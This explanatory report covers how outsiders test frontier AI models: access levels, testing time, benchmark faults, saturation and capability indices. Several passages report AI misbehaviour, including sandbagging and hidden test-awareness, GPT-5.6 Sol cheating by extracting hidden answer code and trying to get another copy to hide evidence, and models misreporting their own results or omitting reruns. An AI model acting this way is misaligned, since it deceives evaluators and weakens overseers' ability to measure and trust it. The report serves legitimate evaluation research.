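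Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide this text from customers. A tester who can read it has a better chance of finding out whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, declined the task or deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. METR examined the reasoning from 81 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs in November 2025 and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. This is modest evidence because METR searched most of the transcripts with an automated monitor, which had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial.

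A company can also show testers the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. A tester who can only count correct answers estimates that chance with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true chance and n is the number of attempts. After 100 attempts, the error is still five percentage points. If the model answers directly with a single letter, a tester who sees the probabilities can read off the 50% from one query. This helps less with long tasks, where success depends on thousands of words in sequence.

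Fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's own data, shows what the model could do for someone willing to train it a little more. This matters most if the company will publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. But testers also need computing power and expertise. OpenAI did the training itself when it wanted worst-case estimates for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and asked outsiders to review its methods, because few organisations outside the major AI companies could have repeated the work.

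Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it works on a task. A tester can search them for signs that the model has an ability its answers don't reveal, or that it has identified the task as a test. Gradients indicate how small changes to the input or weights would alter the output, which helps testers look for prompts or modifications that bring out a hidden ability. A company can provide both through a remote interface without handing over the weights.

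Earlier checkpoints let a tester measure how quickly an ability improved during training. They can also help the tester determine whether later safety training removed the ability or only made the model refuse to use it. Testing can start before the final version exists, though the early results may come from a much weaker model than the final one, as they probably did for Mythos Preview.

Documents and answers from the developer's staff help a tester judge whether a score is close to the best the model can do. METR asked OpenAI whether it knew of evidence against METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and whether it had shared every technique it knew of that drastically improves performance. OpenAI gave assurances on both points, but METR did not independently verify them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a railfree version, raw reasoning, a set-up guide and updated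 answers to a questionnaire from its pilot risk assessments.

### Access Levels and the EU's standard

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access along three dimensions: the model itself, information about it, and time. It calls model access "black-box" if testers see only what the model writes, "grey-box" if they see some of its internal workings, and "white-box" if they see all of them. It then defines three Access Levels, each including everything in the level below.

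| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries with filters on or off, checkpoints, versions without refusals, raw reasoning | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, performance of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Contents of datasets, scaffolding design, full internal reports and transcripts |
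| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code as allowing three standards of "appropriate" access, and match an access level to each. They regard AL1 as the minimum, although a company that provides it may still fall short of the Code.

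The Code itself is less definite. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies agree to give outside testers adequate access, information, time and other resources. Adequate access includes the versions with the fewest safeguards and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and reasoning text. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

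This leaves room for disagreement about activations, and a regulator could reasonably decide that they belong in AL2. Charnock and colleagues place them beyond the state of the art because they knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box access on a closed model. But the Code's definition of the state of the art includes the forefront of research, and researchers have already used such access to find hidden behaviour in open-weight models.

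For continuous monitoring, the Code's timing is a bigger weakness than its wording. The Code requires outside testers for the full assessment that companies complete before putting a model on the market. Earlier in development, companies run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, computing power or stage of training. These tests don't have to meet the same standards, so a company could follow the Code and still use a model internally for weeks before any outsider tests it. It can also skip outside testing if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches for qualified testers and finds none.

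### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that AL1-style access is no longer enough. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and its main concern is that recent models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Ordinary testers cannot edit a model's reasoning, but researchers did so in an experiment with OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

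Even reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect awareness of a test. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed such awareness 0.8% of the time, while analysis of the model's activations found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time.

Apollo Research wants testers to have access to at least the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the relevant tools. If a company has a way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside testers should be able to use it too. They should also get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Unlike a fixed list, this last rule would not need regular updates as methods change.

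The o3 experiment measured how a model chose to behave rather than how well it can perform a hard task. It matters for capability monitoring mainly because a model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform on it. Apollo Research also has an interest in the outcome, since its own work depends on access to models. For tests of hacking or biology, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and a few more weeks of testing time would probably help testers more than access to activations.

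### Theft, trade secrets and staff time

Deeper access creates risks for companies. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack, or leak a method for getting past the safeguards. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and access to activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct some of the weights. Testers who work with several companies may also accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

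The main protection against theft of a model's weights is to keep them on the company's servers and have testers work remotely. The company can also limit how much data leaves the system. If the weights took up one terabyte, a thief copying out one gigabyte a day would need about 1,000 days. Such limits protect trade secrets less well, because facts such as a model's size take up very little data. Limits that are too tight also prevent testers from running enough attempts.

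For sensitive material, Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each tester did, and on-site reading rooms. Other industries already use such measures. Apollo Research expects that sensitive tests could take place in isolated computing environments. Secure enclaves, which let two parties run a computation together without showing each other their data, may eventually help, but they are still cumbersome because everyone has to be online at the same time.

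Testers also need to keep their tasks secret, because a company that stored them could train its next model on them, and later scores would mean little. Companies that sign the Code agree not to store or analyse outside testers' data without permission. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai kept no such data, while OpenAI offered this protection on request where technically feasible. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without this protection. A company that keeps no test data will find it harder to detect misuse by a tester, but it could still record who connected and when.

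Accidents during tests in 2026 added another objection. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that Claude models had reached three organisations' live systems during hacking tests. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing partner, that left internet access on. The incidents were rare, occurring in three of 141,006 runs, and a properly isolated test environment would have prevented them. But Anthropic later paused some outside hacking tests while it reviewed its controls, so one tester's mistake can cause others to lose access. OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, and any outside access would have to work within those controls.

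The objection about staff time is harder to answer, because companies need people to run all these safeguards, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison and use standard terms, so that each test doesn't require a new negotiation. They conclude that AL2 is already feasible.

Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets, but they also give the company some control over what the public learns. OpenAI's contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require its written approval before testers publish. METR says it changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after OpenAI's review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

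### How long testers have had

Companies do not always disclose how much time outsiders had to test a model. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used Claude to collect statements from system cards and testers' reports, then spot-checked them. The table combines these statements with the testers' own accounts.

| Model | Tester | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
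| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card; METR also dates its access to a week before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week for most of the work | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | System card and METR's report respectively, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
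| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week | Charnock and colleagues, citing the system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (2 to 9 April) | System card and SecureBio |

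All of these periods are shorter than the Code's 20 business days, or four weeks. Some companies report longer ones. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that one tester had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok-4. But Charnock and colleagues later wrote that no frontier company appeared to have given testers more than 20 business days, which conflicts with xAI's figure. xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders can't easily check which account is right.

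The time available for useful tests can be much shorter than the official period. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

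Testers sometimes have too little time to complete an assessment. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

### Standing access

A company that grants access one release at a time can withhold it for any release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested earlier models. AISI's series of pre-release results therefore has a gap. Anthropic said that METR had tested the model, and the UK government said that it was still working with the company.

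Under standing access, a company would agree in advance to let an operator test any of its models that met certain conditions. The Code already includes something similar for released models. Companies agree to give enough outside testers free access to their most capable versions on the market, along with the reasoning text and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. For capability monitoring, access would have to begin before release.

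The company could deliver new checkpoints automatically, for example when staff begin to use a model widely or after a set amount of further training. The Code's trigger points cover similar events, but they apply only to the company's own tests. Automatic delivery would have given testers a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the restricted release. Testers could not spend four weeks on every checkpoint, so most checkpoints would get only a short automated test, and those with surprising scores would get a longer one.

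A stable test interface would make results easier to compare. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked a setting for generating several responses at once, so METR's software used more text for each action. METR raised the model's budget to compensate, and warned that comparing how much text different models use could mislead. Under a standing agreement, the company could keep the interface constant and give notice of changes and bugs. It could also keep older models available so that testers could run new tests on all of them. The connection would be a permanent target for attackers, but the company would have to set it up and secure it only once.

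The company would also have to say which of its internal models was the strongest. Otherwise, testers have to guess how far the company is ahead of the model they receive. When METR estimated what OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later, it allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already had an equally capable model for 60 days. If time horizons double every four to seven months, that allowance raises the estimate by about 22% to 41%. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that helped replace the guess, but readers of the report cannot check it.

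"Strongest" would need a definition, because one internal model might be best at hacking and another at biology, and better tools could change the ranking. A workable rule might require the company to name every internal model that beats its best released model on any of an agreed set of tests. The operator would still have to trust the company's answer unless the operator had a legal power to inspect or an embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff.

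## How a test can misstate a model's ability

A tester with full access to a model can still report a misleading score. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 programming tasks, and the model could solve 60 if the tasks were sound, its tools were good and it made an honest effort. Several kinds of error can push the reported score well above or below 60.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Faults in the tasks themselves can make a score too low or too high. If ten of the tasks contain a mistake that makes every correct solution fail, the model will score about 54. If the grader instead passes any answer to those ten, it will score about 64. In the first case, no model can score above 90, so a model that has solved every sound task still appears to have room to improve.

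Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI found flaws in three of the four benchmarks it had enough information to grade. The sample is small, but it suggests that a monitor should audit a benchmark before relying on it, for example by paying specialists to attempt the tasks.

Leaked answers make a score too high. If a model has memorised a share f of the answers and would otherwise solve a share p of the tasks, its score will be

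f + (1 − f)p.

If a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions it hasn't seen before, but 10% of a test's questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score about 64%. The tester rarely knows how many of the questions the model has seen, because companies seldom reveal what is in their training data.

One way to check whether a model is relying on memory is to repeat the test with newer material. Epoch AI tests models on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, so models have read a great deal about it. Epoch AI therefore also tests them on the sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison can't measure how much prior knowledge helped the model, but it suggests that the model was not relying on memory alone.

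Testers can also keep their tasks private. Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Briefcase, a test of 91 office work tasks in four long projects. It published a fifth project to show how the test works, but doesn't count it towards the scores.

### Weak elicitation and small budgets

Weak elicitation makes a score too low. In an unusual example described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safety filters screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for questions about hacking, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that the filters caught. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs could report a mixture of two models' results as Fable 5's score.

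Better tools can also raise a score even when the model's weights stay the same. R&D World reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark when it worked alone and 91.9 in a mode that shares the work among several AI agents. A tester without that mode would have underestimated what a customer could do with the model.

The computing budget can matter much more. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports results at budgets from $1 to $50 per task. Fable 5 scored 11.8% at $1 and 56.4% at $50. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did well on a small budget and improved little with a larger one, and at $50 the two models scored within four points of each other. A test limited to $1 per task would have understated Fable 5's accounting ability.

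A larger budget doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. The models in Mercor's test used only about 65% of the $50 available on average. A monitor can raise the budget until scores stop improving, but this only shows that more money no longer helps with the current tools.

### Cheating and test recognition

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or by using a strategy that the task forbids. If the tester misses the cheating, the score is too high. If the tester finds it and marks the attempt as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not existed. The tester can repair the task and run it again, but this takes time, and scores from before and after the repair are not strictly comparable. New models can also find faults that older ones missed. Stewart (2026) reports in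 the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to correct for because the tester may not notice it. A model that recognizes a test of conduct can look safer than it is, and one that recognizes a test of capability can look less able than it is by deliberately underperforming.

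A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily hold back, and the effect on its score if it does depends on which tasks it recognises. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested, without writing it down, in 6.5% of tasks. If a model recognised a random 6.5% of its tasks and failed them all on purpose, a true score of 60% would fall only to about 56%. But if it failed only the few tasks that would reveal a dangerous skill, its overall score would barely change and the tester would miss the skill.

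### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and could not get a reliable figure. The test, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes it, has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

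where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The few longest tasks have a strong influence on h for an advanced model because it completes almost all the short ones.

METR had good access for an outside tester, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without trained refusals. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set of tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

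The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. At 270 hours, it would be able to do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The remaining data were so limited that the upper limit of the estimate was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

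METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond other leading models in software and research skills, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is plausible, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures, and a long-term trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump.

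METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, and that OpenAI had detected incidents during internal use and reported them. It would worry more if a future model showed far less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. The incidents already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether a model is hiding bad behaviour, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A monitor should therefore be careful about reporting a fall in detected cheating as an improvement.

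METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Two operators using different wording could therefore record different rates for the same model, and anyone tracking the rate over time would have to keep the wording fixed.

### Saturation

A test can also understate a model's ability if its tasks are too easy. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. METR gave only a lower bound because too few of its tasks were long enough for the model to fail.

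The curve shows why saturation hides progress. Suppose for simplicity that b = 1 and that the longest tasks in a test take people eight hours. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours would complete about 67% of them, and one with a time horizon of 32 hours would complete 80%. With ten such tasks, the second model would complete only one or two more than the first, and that difference could easily be due to luck. Saturation also widens the margin of error, which was already a problem for Claude Opus 4.6. That model completed more than 80% of METR's tasks, and its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with an upper limit of about 60 hours.

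Testers can make some tests harder without building new ones. In six months, the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, which nearly saturated the test. At the hardest difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best model won only 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. But few practical skills have a difficulty setting that testers can raise.

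### Whether existing benchmarks can rule out danger

Companies often use low scores to argue that a model is safe to release. If it fails at tasks easier than a dangerous one, it probably can't do the dangerous one either. According to a pessimistic argument from early 2026, this reasoning will soon stop working, because models saturate benchmarks ever faster while harder benchmarks take longer to build and cost more. If progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities.

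If time horizons double every four to seven months, a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 would grow to between 64 and 181 hours by June 2027. A benchmark made in 2026 could show that a 2027 model is unable to do work that takes people several weeks only if it included many tasks of that length.

In some fields, models have already reached or come close to the maximum score on tests. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate an entry-level researcher's job, because the model had reached the top of the scale. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that it could not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Evaluators cannot use a perfect hacking score as evidence that a model is unable to attack a well-defended network, although the score does not prove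 that it can.

Other tests are still far from saturated. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard that a client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index appeared and that Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Two more doublings would bring the score to 63%, so the index may not stay useful for long. In Mercor's accounting test, 58% of the tasks were not fully solved by any model on any attempt.

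Even a benchmark on which models can still improve may be a poor measure of how dangerous they are. A model that fails at animation could still be an excellent hacker. A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails its tasks and the failure shows that the model lacks that ability. The tester must also have good reason to believe that the model was competently equipped and did its best. Few benchmarks meet all of these conditions.

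So the claim that no benchmark from 2026 will rule anything out is probably too strong. The forecast looks largely correct for hacking, and may even be late. For automated research, a few difficult tests from 2026 could still show a real gap in mid-2027 if the models haven't learned the answers.

### Checks against real work

A monitor can also give models the work that people do and judge it by the same standards. In October 2026, Epoch AI did this with its own jobs, giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive. Models got one attempt at each task, without human help.

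*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra did not let the models it was testing write enough text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI system that tests other AI systems can therefore make the budget error too.

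*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a November test that included newer models, none of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

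An index that pools many benchmarks can hide differences in specific skills. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. The model with the lower overall score could therefore be the better choice for work that is mostly coding.

The 17-point gap is somewhat uncertain because the sample is probably small. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and each model's scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the difference between two models would then be about 11 points, or less if both scored low on the same tasks. Any ranking of models also depends partly on which tasks the tester chose, and Epoch AI's idea of good work may differ from other employers'. GDPx, a benchmark of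 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology, produced a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they judged it bad at software engineering.

InnovationEval, another Epoch AI test, measures whether a model can carry out a whole machine learning research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of processing time on AI chips.

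On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from repeating nearly identical runs. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although its write-up suggested it had.

Repeated runs can make a useless method look good because training results vary by chance. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns at all, so a monitor who relied on the models' own reports would have overestimated both.

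Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but they still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique, apparently from memory. Their failure to match the paper suggests that models have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out. The result concerns only one paper, however, and Owen and Bye still describe progress as exceptionally fast.

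Researchers at Princeton University reached a similar result by another method. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, they gave an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments, but the original authors gave its two papers only 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on ideas too early and left much of its time and computing power unused. Some experts thought better supporting software would fix part of the problem, so weak elicitation may have made these scores too low, too.

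### What repeated testing adds

Unlike a single evaluation, a monitor has to reuse its secret tasks, and each round is another chance for them to leak. If every round carried a 2% risk, the tasks would have about a 78% chance of staying secret through a year of monthly tests, but only a 35% chance through a year of weekly ones. Even without a leak, scores can rise if developers train their models on similar tasks.

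Tests based on recent discoveries become outdated even faster. Models probably trained on the SDPO paper came out before Owen and Bye finished their write-up, so a monitor that repeated InnovationEval would need a new paper for almost every round. Unsolved mathematical problems have the same weakness, because later models can learn a solution once somebody publishes it. A monitor could compare all current models fairly by giving them each new problem on the same day, but it could not fairly compare them with the following year's models.

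Retiring tasks that have become too easy also changes the score. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its work tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If a model scored 95% on an easy task and averaged 62% on ten others, its overall average would be 65%. Removing the easy task would lower that average to 62%, even though the model had not changed.

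New tasks are expensive to make. To find out how long a task takes people, testers have to pay specialists to do it. If two specialists each attempted 50 tasks that took 32 hours apiece, they would need 3,200 hours in total, and the bill could easily exceed a million dollars. The work also takes time, so models may be able to do nearly all the new tasks before the testers finish preparing them.

### Studies of people working with AI

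Controlled studies can measure how much a model helps a person, which none of these tests does. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI and compare the results. For a risk such as the misuse of biology, that comparison is closer to what officials need to know than whether the model can answer exam questions. A model might describe every step of a laboratory procedure correctly and still be of little use to a beginner who can't follow its advice. It might also help an expert a great deal despite scoring poorly when tested on its own.

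Studies that compare people working with and without AI need many participants. If 20% of 50 people succeed without AI and 40% of another 50 succeed with it, the estimated benefit is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 37.5 points. These studies are also slow. One study of how AI affects the development of biological weapons took months, and stronger models may have appeared by the time it ended. METR's 2025 study of software developers found no significant gain in productivity, but its method later became less reliable, and METR began to consider surveys and observational data instead.

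A monitor could use studies of how much a model helps beginners mainly to interpret its faster tests. If a study finds that a model with a certain benchmark score gives beginners substantial help, the monitor can treat similar scores as a warning until the next study. The monitor would need to recheck this link regularly, because a later model might get the same score but be much better at explaining what to do.

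## Combining test scores into a capability trend

A monitor that keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones soon has scores that it can't compare directly. A model from 2024 may have taken only tests that every current model passes, and it would have scored close to zero on the tests that current models take. To draw a trend, analysts need to place all the models on a common scale, even those that took none of the same tests.

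### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers, and Epoch AI borrows their solution, which is called item response theory. Its index assumes that

expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The table gives expected scores on two benchmarks with difficulties of 2 and 4, both with a slope of 2.

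| Capability | Score when D = 2 | Score when D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 95% | 27% |
| 4.5 | 99% | 73% |

Each model in the table is one unit more capable than the one above it. On the easier benchmark, these equal steps add 46 points, then 22, then 4. Someone who followed only one benchmark would think progress had almost stopped if it was the easier one, or was accelerating if it was the harder one.

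The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. Epoch AI rates WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) as equally difficult, at 145.4 on its published scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. At 169, the level of the two leading models in October 2026, the formula gives about 87% and 99%. ARC-AGI was better at separating models near 145, but it can hardly separate the leaders now.

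Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a program estimates them together by searching for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They started every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusted them to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

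The method can work with so many gaps only if enough models have taken the same benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 73% on one benchmark and model B scores 27% on another, and both benchmarks have a slope of 2. A's capability is then half a unit above the difficulty of A's benchmark, and B's is half a unit below the difficulty of B's benchmark. These scores don't show which model is more capable, because the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks is unknown. Now suppose a third model scores 95% on A's benchmark and 27% on B's. Its capability must be 1.5 units above the first difficulty and half a unit below the second, so B's benchmark is two units harder. B is therefore one unit more capable than A, despite its lower score. In practice, analysts need many shared models, because they also have to estimate the slopes and because scores are noisy.

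The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so analysts must choose two reference scores. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model scoring 150 is not 15% better than one scoring 130, and a ten-point gain may matter more in practice at some points on the scale than at others.

Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The reason for this rule follows from the formula. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of s when the expected score is 50%, Epoch AI's assumptions imply that one score p determines the model's capability with an error of roughly

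2s / (a√(p(1 − p))).

The error in a model's estimated capability is about five times larger when the model scores 99% on a benchmark than when it scores 50%. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of benchmarks, so about 25 benchmarks with scores of 99% provide as much information as one with a score of 50%.

Ho and colleagues explain that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A benchmark split into two similar halves would count double. The formula predicts the scores of specialised models poorly. Claude models did better than it predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and worse on one that uses images. In a long-running monitor, each new fit can also change the scores of old models. The operator should therefore recalculate and publish the whole series each time, and keep the earlier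 versions so that readers can see what changed.

### METR's time horizon

A second common scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It is measured in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret than index points.

METR (2026) set out the calculation in a March note. The tests consist of about 230 tasks from some 80 families of similar tasks. METR times skilled people as they complete each task. If nobody has been timed on a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take them. Each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR gives tasks in large families less weight, so a family of 16 counts for only four times as much as a single task. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures.

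The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulties come from how long people take on the tasks instead of from other models' scores, so METR can place a model on the scale without comparing it with any other model.

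A time horizon of 12 hours describes how much human labour a task would take, not how long the model can work alone, as METR (2026) has clarified. The model may finish the task much sooner, and it may not do so reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, but its 80% time horizon was only a little over one hour.

In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time may have fallen to about four months in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months for METR's original plot, which fits the plot's later years better than the whole period. Over a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four.

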